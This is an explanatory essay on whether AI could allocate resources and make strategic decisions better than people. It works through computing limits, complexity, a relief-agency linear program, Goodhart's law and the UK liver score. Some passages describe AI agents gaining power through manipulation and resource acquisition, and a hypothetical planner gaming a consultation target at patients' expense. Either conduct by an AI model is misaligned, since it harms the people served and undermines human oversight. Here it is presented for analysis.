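# Whether AI could allocate resources better than people and take over strategic decisions

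## The argument and what would count as showing it

An *allocation problem* is the choice of how to divide limited resources, such as money, trucks, hospital beds or the hours of trained people, among competing uses. Governments, companies, armies and charities mostly settle these problems through managers, committees, budgets and markets, with computers doing some of the arithmetic. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect machines eventually to do the whole job better than people, and then to decide strategy, meaning what an organisation or a country should aim at and what it should risk to achieve it. In a 2024 interview for *Cafe Economics*, a feature in the International Monetary Fund's magazine F&D, the historian Yuval Noah Harari described economics as setting priorities when resources are few and desires many. He also called AI the first technology that can make decisions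 by itself. It is a fairly short step from those two remarks to the idea of an economy run by AI.

### The premises

One form of the argument starts from planes and rockets. In steps:

1. Machines already exceed people in speed and strength.
2. Planes and rockets stop improving when they reach material limits.
3. Algorithms (step-by-step procedures that a computer can carry out) have no such limits.
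4. Allocating resources and planning strategy are work for algorithms.
5. So AI could surpass people at allocation and strategy, and would then take them on.

Nobody disputes premise 1, but people use it in different ways. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, cites skyscrapers, bulldozers and airplanes as precedents. It argues that people have built things larger, stronger and faster than themselves, so they can probably build better thinkers too. It predicts that machines will outdo people in fields including economic and military strategy. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, extends the same reasoning from the steam engine to cognition, and adds that game-playing programs struggled against people at Go for a while and then quickly surpassed them. The plane-and-rocket version instead uses the airplane as a contrast,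 because airplanes reached a limit that software supposedly will not.

Premise 2 is right that airliners stopped getting faster, but material limits are only part of the reason. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski described the history in a 2014 talk, *Web Design* (Idle Words). The Boeing 707 of the 1950s crossed the Atlantic at nearly 1,000 kilometres an hour, and the 787, the most advanced airliner when he spoke, flies slower. Yet engineers had built aircraft that cruised at three times the speed of sound, and Concorde carried passengers for 25 years. He argued that each gain in speed cost more in fuel and exotic materials, that sonic booms and damage to the ozone layer were problems nobody had planned for, and that crossing the planet in half a day was good enough for most travellers. So speed was largely limited by what people would pay for and put up with. He also argued that computing would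 level off in the same way, which is the opposite of premise 3.

*Yuval Noah Harari's Bad Argument About AI Ruling The World* reprints the published argument closest to premise 3, which is Harari's own. Harari argues that organisms are algorithms, and that a calculation does not depend on the material of the calculator. For example, two beads plus two beads make four whether the abacus is wood, iron or plastic. He concludes that there is no reason to think organic algorithms can do things that non-organic ones will never replicate or surpass. If every step is correct, it follows only that silicon could reach the same answers as neurons. How quickly it reaches them and how much energy it uses do depend on the material.

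Premise 3 is also stronger than it has to be. A machine can outdo people as long as its ceiling is higher than theirs, even if its abilities are limited. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction to the idea of minds far beyond human ability, describes a self-improving AI speeding up until it hits "some physical limit", and its argument still works with that limit. AISafety.info gives a better reason than the abacus for thinking that the ceiling is higher. Evolution cannot plan ahead, and humans are the first generally intelligent design that worked, so it would be odd if they were also close to the best one.

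Premise 4 is the weakest. Analysts at the think tank Brookings (2020) thought machines might well replace people where a decision problem is well-defined and relevant data is plentiful, but that military problems seldom fit that description. They expected AI to increase the need for people to work out which data to collect, which predictions to make and which decisions to take. Their forecast may be out of date, because they were writing before today's large language models, or LLMs (programs trained on huge bodies of text to predict words), which can at least attempt an ambiguous problem. But premise 4 still doesn't distinguish between work on problems that are already well-defined and work on problems that somebody must first define.

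### Could, does, should

Premise 5 combines several conclusions that need different evidence: that AI could in principle be better than people, that it could be better now, that it should be given the decision, and that it will be given the decision whether or not it should. A good argument for one of these often doesn't support the others.

The claim in principle is about what some possible machine could do. The online essay *plenty of room above us* argues that machines already far surpass people at arithmetic, and that nothing in principle stops them from doing the same at technology design or general reasoning. A contributor to War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, applies this idea to command in war, and finds no reason to believe that the human brain has inherent advantages that sufficiently advanced technology could not match. The contributor recommends that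 research and development proceed on that assumption, which is a reasonable bet. The absence of a known obstacle is decent evidence that such a machine is possible, but it is not evidence about which machine will do it or when.

There are also positive reasons to think AI could make strategic decisions better than people. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) starts from the structural limits on human attention, memory and computation, which people cannot overcome by trying harder. An LLM has absorbed far more cases than any one person, so it may weigh the available cues more accurately. The same person also often gives different answers to the same question. To rebut the claim in principle, a critic would have to name something that good strategic decisions require and that no machine could have.

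Showing that AI is "better now" requires a contest in which both sides face the same problem with the same information and starting resources, and something neither side controls settles who did better. Games meet these conditions. A 2023 article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, lists ways in which game-playing agents beat human players, including speed, coordination and resource management. It also warns that the agents are brittle and can fail to adapt when the rules change slightly. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* cites work by Allen and McDonald (2026) in which LLMs outperformed human decision-makers in stylised strategic simulations with well-defined payoffs. In all these cases, people had set the rules and scoring beforehand. Whether the advantage carries over to decisions without preset rules and scoring needs to be tested separately.

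Finance is the usual precedent for the claim that AI will take over strategic decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) says that human traders once made every trading decision and that algorithms now account for over 78% of them, citing a 2020 source from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. This shows that an industry will hand over decisions in bulk when machines are fast and success is measured in money. It is weaker evidence about strategy, since a trading algorithm typically works within a mandate that people chose. Better performance also doesn't guarantee adoption. Concorde was by far the faster airliner, but slower ones stayed in service after it was retired. Whether AI should take over strategic decisions is a separate question, because delegation (giving a system authority to decide, as distinct from asking it for advice) raises questions of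 responsibility that can't be settled by showing that AI is more skilled.

### Better than whom?

"Better than people" does not specify which people. The *comparator* is whoever or whatever the AI is compared with in a test. It could be one person, an expert team, a whole organisation, a fixed rule, or people using AI. A result against one comparator may not hold against another.

An AI might outperform a manager only because its answers are steadier. If five managers answer separately and their random errors are independent and of similar size, the average of their answers has a typical random error of about 45% of a single manager's (one divided by the square root of five), which removes over half of the AI's advantage. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* frames the comparison as a shift from idiosyncratic human error toward systematic model error. Systematic error does not average out, because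 copies of one model, given the same facts, will tend to make the same mistake.

Organisations are harder to outperform than their individual members because departments check one another and customers or suppliers can leave. *Machines Bureaucracies and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, groups markets and bureaucracies with computers. When each was introduced, people often described it as a reliable, value-free process for allocating resources efficiently, but experience with markets and bureaucracies then exposed the values built into them. Markets and bureaucracies already allocate resources, so showing that an AI planner outperforms a single manager does not show that it outperforms either of them.

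The simplest comparison for an AI is a fixed rule, such as "reorder when stock falls below 100 boxes", and sometimes the AI loses to it. If an AI beats a group of volunteers but loses to the rule, the volunteers were a poor benchmark. People using AI are the hardest comparison to beat, because their performance improves as the tools do.

The most demanding version comes from LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI. The post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* is a proposal to track "strategically superhuman" agents, meaning AI agents that can outdo even the most capable human groups at acting strategically in the real world. Its writer complains that the usual milestones, such as "artificial general intelligence", leave open which abilities matter. An agent that cannot solve a Rubik's Cube can pay someone who can. The skills that do matter, on this account, are those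 of outstanding chief executives, officers and statesmen:

- predicting the world, and above all predicting individuals and groups;
- persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building;
- planning and acquiring resources over years, and changing the plan as things change.

The writer is motivated by safety, and claims that AI agents will not threaten humanity's survival before they reach at least human level in this sense, but that the danger is likely to follow soon after.

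One commenter objected that if people get stronger by using AI, "better than the best human groups" becomes a harder standard, and an AI might never meet it however powerful it became. The writer accepted this, since human strategic capacity has always changed (crowdfunding was once a new form of coordination), but doubted it would keep AI from meeting the standard, because AI systems could adopt most of the same improvements. Another commenter objected that a strategically gifted agent running on a laptop with little money would fail to do much. The writer answered that the definition covers action in a real situation, not reasoning alone, so the agent counts as strategically superhuman only if it has the means to rival the most capable human groups. The commenter remained doubtful but granted that an LLM with better strategy than any human and, say, $10 billion could do a fair bit of damage.

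The reply saves the definition by counting resources as part of skill, so a mediocre planner with a vast budget may outrank a brilliant one with none. That may be right for measuring danger, but it is awkward for judging whether AI *decides* better. The obvious fix is to give both sides the same resources at the start. A test that kept budgets equal throughout would leave out the ability to acquire more, which is one of the skills on the list.

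### An allocation problem with a known best answer

Some allocation problems are simple enough that "better" has an exact meaning. Suppose a relief agency has 100 truck-days and 60 nurse-days to use (a truck-day is one truck for one day). It can open clinics and food depots.

| | Truck-days | Nurse-days | People helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinic | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| One food depot | 4 | 1 | 60 |
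| Available | 100 | 60 | |

The *objective* is the quantity that a plan should make as large or as small as possible. Here it is the number of people helped. With *c* clinics and *d* depots, that number is 50*c* + 60*d*. A *constraint* is a limit that a plan must respect, and this agency has two, besides the fact that it cannot open a negative number of anything:

- trucks: 2*c* + 4*d* ≤ 100
- nurses: 3*c* + *d* ≤ 60

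The objective and the constraints are all weighted sums, so this is a *linear program*. On a graph, the plans that stay within the limits form a flat-sided shape with four corners, and in a linear program of this kind at least one best plan is always at a corner. One corner is doing nothing. Another is 20 clinics and no depots, which uses all the nurses and helps 1,000 people. A third is 25 depots and no clinics, which uses all the trucks and helps 1,500.

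Both resources run out at the last corner. The nurse limit then gives *d* = 60 − 3*c*. Putting that into the truck limit gives 2*c* + 4(60 − 3*c*) = 100, or 240 − 10*c* = 100, so *c* = 14 and *d* = 18. The plan helps 50 × 14 + 60 × 18 = 1,780 people. A sensible logistics officer estimating without this calculation might have chosen 12 clinics and 19 depots, which uses every truck-day but leaves five nurse-days idle and helps 1,740 people.

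If the agency had one more truck-day, the best plan would be 13.9 clinics and 18.3 depots, helping 1,793 people, 13 more than before. With one more nurse-day instead, it would be 14.4 clinics and 17.8 depots, helping 1,788 people, a gain of 8. These gains are the *shadow prices* of the two resources, the amounts by which one more unit of each would improve the best achievable result. The fractions make sense if a site can open for part of the period. If it cannot, the problem is no longer a plain linear program and is usually harder to solve.

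Shadow prices also help the agency judge new options. If another charity offers a truck-day in exchange for a nurse-day, the agency should accept, because it gains 13 and loses 8. A proposed vaccination round that takes one truck-day and two nurse-days has to help more than 13 + 16 = 29 people to be worth adding to the plan. The prices hold only within a range. With 60 nurse-days, a truck-day is worth 13 people until the agency has 240 truck-days. After that, an extra truck-day is worth nothing, because there are no nurses left to send with the truck.

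The shadow prices can also be used to prove that 1,780 is the maximum. A clinic uses 2 truck-days and 3 nurse-days, which at those prices are worth 2 × 13 + 3 × 8 = 50, exactly the number of people it helps. A depot uses 4 truck-days and 1 nurse-day, worth 4 × 13 + 1 × 8 = 60, which is also the number it helps. Any plan therefore helps 13 people for each truck-day it uses and 8 for each nurse-day. Since no plan can use more than 100 truck-days and 60 nurse-days, none can help more than 1,300 + 480 = 1,780 people. On a problem this small, a superintelligence could reach the answer faster than a clerk working by hand, but it could not find a better plan.

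### What makes a decision strategic

The agency's table came from judgment rather than calculation. Somebody chose to count people helped, to count a patient treated the same as a person fed, and to estimate the figures at 50 and 60. Whoever set up the problem also assumed that the agency was already in the region, with its trucks and nurses available.

A *strategic decision* is a choice of aims or large commitments that is costly to reverse, has delayed results and often depends on what rivals do. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* describes strategic decisions in business as choices among long-term courses of action that can determine how a firm performs. The relief agency might have to decide whether to enter the region at all. Entering would mean a three-year lease for a warehouse and a fleet, and nobody would know for two years whether the depots were feeding people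 or undercutting local farmers.

The problem changes if an armed group controls the main road. The group watches where the food goes and starts raiding depot convoys, and the resulting escorts and detours raise the requirement for each depot from 4 truck-days to 6. The old plan of 14 clinics and 18 depots would now need 136 truck-days, and the agency has 100. The best plan under the new numbers is about 16 clinics and 11 depots (exactly 16.25 and 11.25), which helps roughly 1,490 people. But the group can see that plan too, and may target the clinics next. One of the figures in the table now depends on what the group decides, and the group is reacting to the agency's decisions. A computer can solve the table again in an instant each time, but the agency has to guess what the group will do before it signs the lease, and it won't find out until its trucks are on the road.

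## Whether algorithms are free of material limits

Computing has material limits because an algorithm produces an answer only when it runs on a physical system, which uses energy, gives off heat and takes time. The plane-and-rocket comparison assumes that matter limits vehicles but not algorithms, which is true only of algorithms in the abstract. The important questions are how far away computing's limits are and whether they affect planning.

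### Why planes and rockets levelled off

At a given height, drag (the resistance of the air) grows roughly with the square of an aircraft's speed. Flying twice as fast therefore takes about four times the force, and about four times the energy for each kilometre. Climbing into thinner air avoids much of that increase, but near the speed of sound the aircraft starts to create shock waves, which add more drag. Concorde at cruising speed got about 7 units of lift for every unit of drag, while a Boeing 747 gets about 17, so Concorde's engines had to push more than twice as hard to hold up the same weight.

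Flying faster also heats the aircraft. Air that comes to a stop against the nose rises in absolute temperature by a factor of about 1 + 0.2*M*², where *M* is the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. Airliners cruise in air at about −56 °C, so the nose would reach roughly 117 °C at twice the speed of sound and 334 °C at three times. Ordinary aluminium alloys weaken well below 334 °C, so builders have to use titanium or steel, which cost more to buy and shape. Faster airliners are still possible but get steadily more expensive, and Cegłowski's history of the airliner showed that most travellers settled for the slower plane.

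Rockets have a harder limit. A rocket moves by throwing mass out behind it, and it has to carry all of that mass until it throws it. The rocket equation gives the result:

Δ*v* = *v*ₑ × ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁)

Here Δ*v* is the rocket's total change in speed, *v*ₑ is its exhaust speed, *m*₀ is its mass at launch, *m*₁ is its mass without propellant, and ln is the natural logarithm. Reaching low orbit takes a Δ*v* of about 9.4 kilometres a second, according to the online explainer *The Rocket Equation*. This is more than orbital speed because gravity and air resistance slow the rocket on the way up. Chemical fuels give exhaust speeds of roughly 3 to 4 kilometres a second. At an exhaust speed of 3.4, 9.4 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 2.76 and *e* to the power 2.76 is about 16, so the rocket must weigh about 16 times as much with propellant as without it. Propellant therefore makes up about 94% of the launch mass, leaving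 about 6% for the tanks, engines and payload.

Each additional 2.4 kilometres per second doubles that ratio. Dropping empty stages on the way up helps, but a real rocket on the pad is still 85 to 90% propellant and less than 2% payload, according to the NASA astronaut Don Pettit in the Keck Institute for Space Studies' *Tyranny of the Rocket Equation*. Shortt (2017), writing for the Planetary Society, gives the extreme case of the New Horizons probe to Pluto, which weighed 478 kilograms, while the whole vehicle weighed about 570,000 kilograms at launch. Pettit assumes that engineers can manage at most 96% propellant. On that assumption, *If Earth Were 50 Percent Larger, We Might Be Stuck Here* reports that people on a somewhat bigger planet could not leave it with chemical rockets.

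Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, drew the contrast with computing in *Plateau of Progress*, a post on his blog The Technium. The post discusses a chart in which the top speed of human vehicles climbs for two centuries and then levels off in recent decades. Kelly observed that the technologies that keep doubling are mostly based on information, while those based on energy, such as transport and batteries, generally fail to keep up. This describes the history fairly and is probably the best support for the plane-and-rocket argument, but computers also run on energy.

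### What a computation costs

Most steps in an ordinary computer throw information away. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) uses the example of an AND gate, a tiny circuit that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If the output is 0, three different pairs of inputs could have produced it, and the circuit keeps no record of which. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin), that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Reversible computing, which ordinary chips do not use, is the only way around this minimum, because a reversible machine can always reconstruct its inputs from its outputs and so never erases anything.

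Current chips also use far more energy than the physical minimum. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) assumed that each arithmetic operation erases about ten bits. On that assumption, the physical limit is about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They estimated that current chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, which means chips use roughly three million times the minimum energy.

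Much of that gap is out of reach for current chip technology. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated a limit for CMOS, the standard technology for making processors, by adding up the energy used in switching transistors, charging wires and leakage. They concluded that chips could become about 200 times more efficient than those of 2023, though they aimed only for accuracy within a factor of ten. The figure is low partly because a transistor probably needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum to hold a bit reliably.

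Moving data also takes a lot of energy. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, one operation on 16-bit numbers takes about 150 femtojoules, and fetching a single bit from memory takes about 5,000. Fetching one 16-bit number takes over 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it. They also report that efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000. At that pace, chips would use up a 200-fold improvement in about 20 years and then level off, much as airliners did, unless another technology replaced CMOS.

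Distance also limits computation. Nvidia's H100 AI chip runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, and light travels only 16 centimetres in one cycle. A bigger computer can do more things at once, but signals take longer to cross it. Between London and New York, light needs at least 18.6 thousandths of a second, or about 34 million cycles. An AI running a company from data centres in both cities would coordinate much faster than any board of directors, but, like branch offices, each half would always be acting on slightly outdated information about the other.

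### How much room is left

Davidson and colleagues measured how much further AI could improve in terms of *effective compute*. A tenfold gain means getting results that would previously have taken ten times as much computing. They considered three ways to increase effective compute, leaving aside human and political obstacles.

| Source of growth | Estimated room | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | About 10¹³ times | Matching the efficiency of human learning gives a factor of 10⁵; better data and better algorithms than the brain's give 10⁴ to 10¹² more |
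| Better chips | About 200 times with the present technology, or a few million times near Landauer's minimum | The physical limits above |
| More chips | About 10⁵ times on Earth, and 10⁹ times more with solar power in space | AI takes 100 times its present share of electricity, and solar power multiplies the total supply by about 3,000 |

The software figure is the largest and least certain. It is based partly on an estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations and a guess that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10²⁹. Dividing the second by the first gives the factor of 10⁵, which assumes that an operation in a chip is about as useful as one in a brain. The rest comes from judgments about how poorly people study and how poor evolution's designs are. The full range for software is 10⁹ to 10¹⁷, so the high estimate is a hundred million times the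 low one.

A gain in effective compute also does not necessarily improve decisions. Extra computing helps only if a better plan exists and the computing can find it. Once somebody has found the best plan for a problem like the relief agency's table of clinics and depots, more computing cannot improve it.

Software may not be able to improve that far without more chips, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a model in which extra researchers, human or artificial, can only partly make up for a fixed stock of chips. The maximum speed-up depends heavily on a parameter for how well thinking substitutes for chips. If both inputs get equal weight, a value of −0.2 means that even unlimited researchers speed up progress by at most about 32 times, while −0.5 lowers that ceiling to 4 times and −0.1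 raises it to 1,024. The right value is hard to measure because no laboratory has ever had unlimited researchers.

Electricity is another limit. In early 2025 Davidson and colleagues estimated that data centres used 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity and AI 0.1 to 0.3%, or very roughly 3 to 10 gigawatts on average for AI. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) reviews a forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected the most advanced models to run on 10 gigawatts by 2028 and 100 gigawatts, the output of about 100 typical power plants, by 2030. The 2030 figure is at least ten times the early 2025 estimate for all the world's AI, and the reviewer thought it absurd to expect so much building in six years. Whoever is right about the date, an AI planner needs chips and power that hospitals, factories and other computers also need, so its plans should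 account for the resources it uses itself.

### Problems that outgrow the computer

Some limits on computing would remain even if energy were cheap. Suppose the relief agency has 100 candidate projects and must fund each one in full or not at all. Each yes-or-no choice doubles the number of combinations, so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that checked 10¹⁸ combinations a second would need about 40,000 years to check them all. A machine 1,000 times faster could handle only about ten more projects in the same time, because ten more projects multiply the combinations by 1,024.

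Checking every combination of 200 projects is physically infeasible. Even if an ordinary computer erased only one bit per combination, using the minimum energy set by Landauer's principle, it would need the Sun's entire output for about 380,000 years.

Computational complexity is the study of how the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets larger. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. For many problems, a proposed answer is quick to check even if it is hard to find. If someone claims that a set of projects fits the budget and helps at least 50,000 people, a clerk can check by adding up the costs and the numbers of people helped. Problems whose answers are quick to check form the class NP. A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient method for solving it would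 give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Choosing the best set of all-or-nothing projects within a budget is NP-hard. Nobody has found an efficient method for any NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it.

Some sceptics take this as a reason to doubt that AI will ever far surpass people. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued that interesting real-world problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. On this view, a much better mind can solve only slightly bigger problems and get only slightly better results. He suggested that if designing intelligence is this kind of problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it might be able to design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

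The essayist Gwern Branwen set out this argument premise by premise in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and rejected nearly all of it. An AI would not have to design a worse successor, since it could copy itself. More importantly, NP-hardness concerns methods that find the exact best answer in every case, including the worst one. Somebody planning deliveries can accept a very good route and will rarely meet the worst case. The classic example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities. It is NP-hard, yet Gwern reports that researchers have solved cases with up to 85,900 cities exactly. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, by 2007 they had found a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. The programs they use can rule out vast numbers of routes without examining each one.

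This is a good answer to the claim that machines can't solve hard problems, but it also weakens some hopes for superintelligence, because it leaves almost no room for improvement on problems of this kind. If existing software already finds a tour within 0.0474% of the shortest, no planner, however intelligent, can shorten that tour by more than 0.0474%.

Complexity limits brains as much as chips, so it cannot by itself show which does better. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, pointed out that robots would not need to solve every NP problem efficiently to defeat humanity, only to have better rules of thumb than people have. Small advantages can also add up. Based on their ratings, the 2016 chess program Komodo would be expected to score 94% in a single game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If every game is counted as a win or a loss, Komodo would be expected to win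 about 99.8% of five-game matches.

The chess example makes compounding look easier than it is in strategy. Chess games repeat under the same rules, and a player who loses one can start the next on equal terms. A chief executive may make one major acquisition in a career, and if it goes wrong, the company may not survive to try again. Gwern's other example, a shipping firm that cuts the last 1 or 2% of inefficiency from its planning, is more convincing because such firms plan routes every day and their profit margins are only a few per cent of revenue.

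### Carrying out the plan

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, argues that a shortage of intelligence does not hold back economic growth today. Growth depends on making real objects, which product designers get right by trial and error. He also expects fast growth to run short of land, water and energy. One of his examples is a city without clean water. Engineers know what a good water system looks like, but residents refuse to pay more, the water authority's workers fear for their jobs, businesses object to having the streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs make money by reselling water and will fight to keep doing it.

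In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of thinking holds back progress. Researchers cannot speed up a cell's metabolism, so experiments on ageing take months or years however clever they are. Physicists cannot learn what happens to subatomic particles without building a collider. Nautilus similarly argues that nobody can make far more of one advanced product without making far more of all its parts, and that the people who approve and build things are slow. CERN, the European physics laboratory, spent years and $20 million just on a plan for its next collider.

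These objections are strong against forecasts of an overnight transformation. They are weaker against the claim that AI could allocate resources better, because allocation is only a problem when resources are limited. If the relief agency had unlimited trucks and nurses, it could run every project and would have nothing to decide. Better planning helps when the agency cannot get more trucks. Even the Nautilus reviewer, who expects the robot factories to take decades, thinks an AI able to read the whole scientific literature would find new uses for failed drugs without any new research.

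But once the relief agency has its best plan, it can help more people only if it gets more trucks and nurses or a better kind of clinic, which again depends on factories, training and experiments.

Fukuyama's water example falls somewhere between the two. He writes that a superintelligent machine might understand the city's politics but could not overcome them. That seems too strong. Cities do sometimes get water systems built, because someone works out whom to compensate, which district to start with and when to hold the vote. Fukuyama himself says the missing piece is an implementation plan for the particular city, and making such a plan is strategic work that an AI might do well. Still, the gangs will also be making plans, and somebody with authority and money has to act on the AI's plan.

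### Where people stand below the ceiling

There is a good case that the limit of intelligence lies well above the human level. Kelly asks what evidence there is that it lies above that level at all, and several replies start from constraints specific to the brain. A commenter on the forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* noted that neurons fire about 1 to 100 times a second, far more slowly than chips, and that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. A response to Kelly, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, argues more generally that the trade-offs in evolved brains need not apply to machines. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on Princeton CITP's technology-policy blog, calls it almost certain that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours.

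A high physical limit does not imply that any AI will get close to it. The speed of light is over a million times the speed of an airliner, yet airliners have flown at about the same speed for sixty years.

Even if material limits keep AI from advancing far, it could still plan better than people do. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* predicts that shortages of computing power, data and new knowledge, along with the unpredictability of the world, will stop AI at around the human level, "give or take a magnitude". The result would be something like a very intelligent person who kept all human knowledge in their head. No such person has ever existed, and one who did would probably plan better than most of the committees that now do the planning. Chemical rockets also show that a technology close to its limit can far exceed human ability, since they put people into orbit at more than 600 times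 the speed of the fastest sprinter.

How much an AI could gain depends on how far people fall short of the best decision, and we can measure that shortfall for only some problems. The shadow prices in the relief agency's table were proof that its logistics officer was about 2% short. We have no such proof for the choice of whether to enter the region, so an experienced director might be 2% or 90% short of the best decision.

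## Deciding what the plan should aim at

Someone must define "best" before a director's decision can be judged 90% short of it. A computer needs the same definition, called an objective, before it can compare two plans. The limits on trucks and nurses rule out some plans but do not rank the rest. Without an objective, a plan that opens no clinics and no depots is as good as any other.

The relief agency's objective was the number of people helped, which gives equal weight to treating a patient and feeding a person. Suppose its board decides that each clinic patient should count four times as much, because the clinics are treating cholera. A clinic then scores 200 points instead of 50, and a depot still scores 60.

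| Plan | Points if everyone counts equally | Points if patients count four times |
|---|---|---|
| 14 clinics, 18 depots | 1,780 | 3,880 |
| 20 clinics, no depots | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| No clinics, 25 depots | 1,500 | 1,500 |

The best plan is now 20 clinics and no depots, even though the trucks, nurses and algorithm are the same. Compared with the old plan, 300 more patients get treatment and 1,080 fewer people get food. The shadow price of a truck-day falls to zero because the new plan leaves 60 idle, while that of a nurse-day is about 67 points. The agency should now look to trade truck-days for nurse-days, whereas before it gained by doing the reverse.

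The best plan is 14 clinics and 18 depots as long as treating a patient counts between 0.6 and 3.6 times as much as feeding a person. Above 3.6 (1,080 divided by 300), the best plan treats 300 more patients and feeds 1,080 fewer people. Board members who put the weight at 1, 2 and 3 therefore don't need to settle their disagreement, but members split between 3.5 and 3.7 do, because their choice changes the plan. A computer can calculate which disagreements matter, but it can't determine which weight is right.

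Choosing a weight of 4 is a strategic decision, even though the weight looks like a technical setting, because it means closing every depot, dismissing most of the drivers and turning a general relief agency into a medical one. The board makes that decision before the computer starts. In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Zou (2025) thinks AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, but he lists choosing an objective among the serious problems that comprehensive AI planning would still face.

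### How a proxy fails

The agency wants people to be healthy, but consultations are easier to count. The count is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the agency wants. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control. The usual modern version of *Goodhart's law* is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

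Suppose the agency tells an AI planner to maximise consultations and lets it set their length. Each nurse works eight hours a day, and shorter visits solve fewer patients' problems:

| Length of visit | Visits per nurse per day | Share that solve the problem | Patients actually helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 24 | 90% | 22 |
| 15 minutes | 32 | 85% | 27 |
| 10 minutes | 48 | 60% | 29 |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 10% | 10 |

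At first the proxy works, because most of the time cut is spare, and shortening visits from 20 minutes to 15 raises both the count and the number of patients helped. Cutting them to 10 raises the count by half but helps only a couple more patients. Cutting them to 5 doubles the count, but the number helped falls by two-thirds. A manager who trims a few minutes and then stops would do well with this target, but a planner that tries every length would choose five minutes because it gives the highest count in the agency's history.

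A better optimiser can make a bad target more harmful. The easy ways to raise a proxy measure often also serve the real goal. Once those run out, the remaining ways undermine that goal, and a better optimiser is more likely to find them.

A proxy can also mislead through error. Suppose the planner scores 1,000 candidate plans, and each score is the plan's true value plus an independent random error. If values and errors both follow bell curves of the same width, then on average half of the winning plan's lead over a typical plan is error. The winner is still a good plan, but not as good as its score suggests. Rare large errors are worse. If a typing mistake records 5,000 patients at a clinic that has 50, plans that include that clinic will win every time. Staff who know the target may also report false figures, but that is a problem of gathering facts.

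### The UK's liver score

The UK doesn't have enough donor livers for everyone who needs one. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates them, set up a working unit in 2013 to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it, according to its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes how planners then used a simulation to compare three ways of allocating each liver: by need (who is worst off without it), by utility (who would do best with it) or by benefit (the difference it makes). Allocating by benefit produced fewer deaths on the list and the most years of life. Since March 2018, benefit has determined the order in which most adults on the national list are offered livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria.

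The difficulty came from how the scheme measured benefit. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the Transplant Benefit Score as estimated five-year survival after a transplant minus estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. If a transplant would give a 30-year-old another 40 years, the score counts only the first five. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues say the developers chose this cut-off for convenience, because they had only five years of follow-up data readily available.

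Researchers modelled the effect using 1,808 patients from the Scottish liver unit in Edinburgh. The figures are medians, in days:

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the standard measures of liver disease, yet the older group's median score was nearly twice as high. Because the count stops at five years, almost everybody appears to do about equally well after a transplant, so patients differ mainly in how soon they would die without one. Narayanan and colleagues point out that a scheme introduced to account for benefit therefore mostly measures need. The stopping point can even reverse the order of priority. Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes a 2008 proposal for allocating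 American kidneys that would also have maximised life-years gained, but would always have put younger recipients first.

Counting survival over a longer period would not necessarily put young adults far ahead for livers. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* estimates a gain of 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those aged 70 or more. Its method also stops counting at a fixed point, so it probably understates the gain for the youngest. Still, the gains for patients aged 30 to 49 and 50 to 69 are about equal, far from a twofold advantage for the older group.

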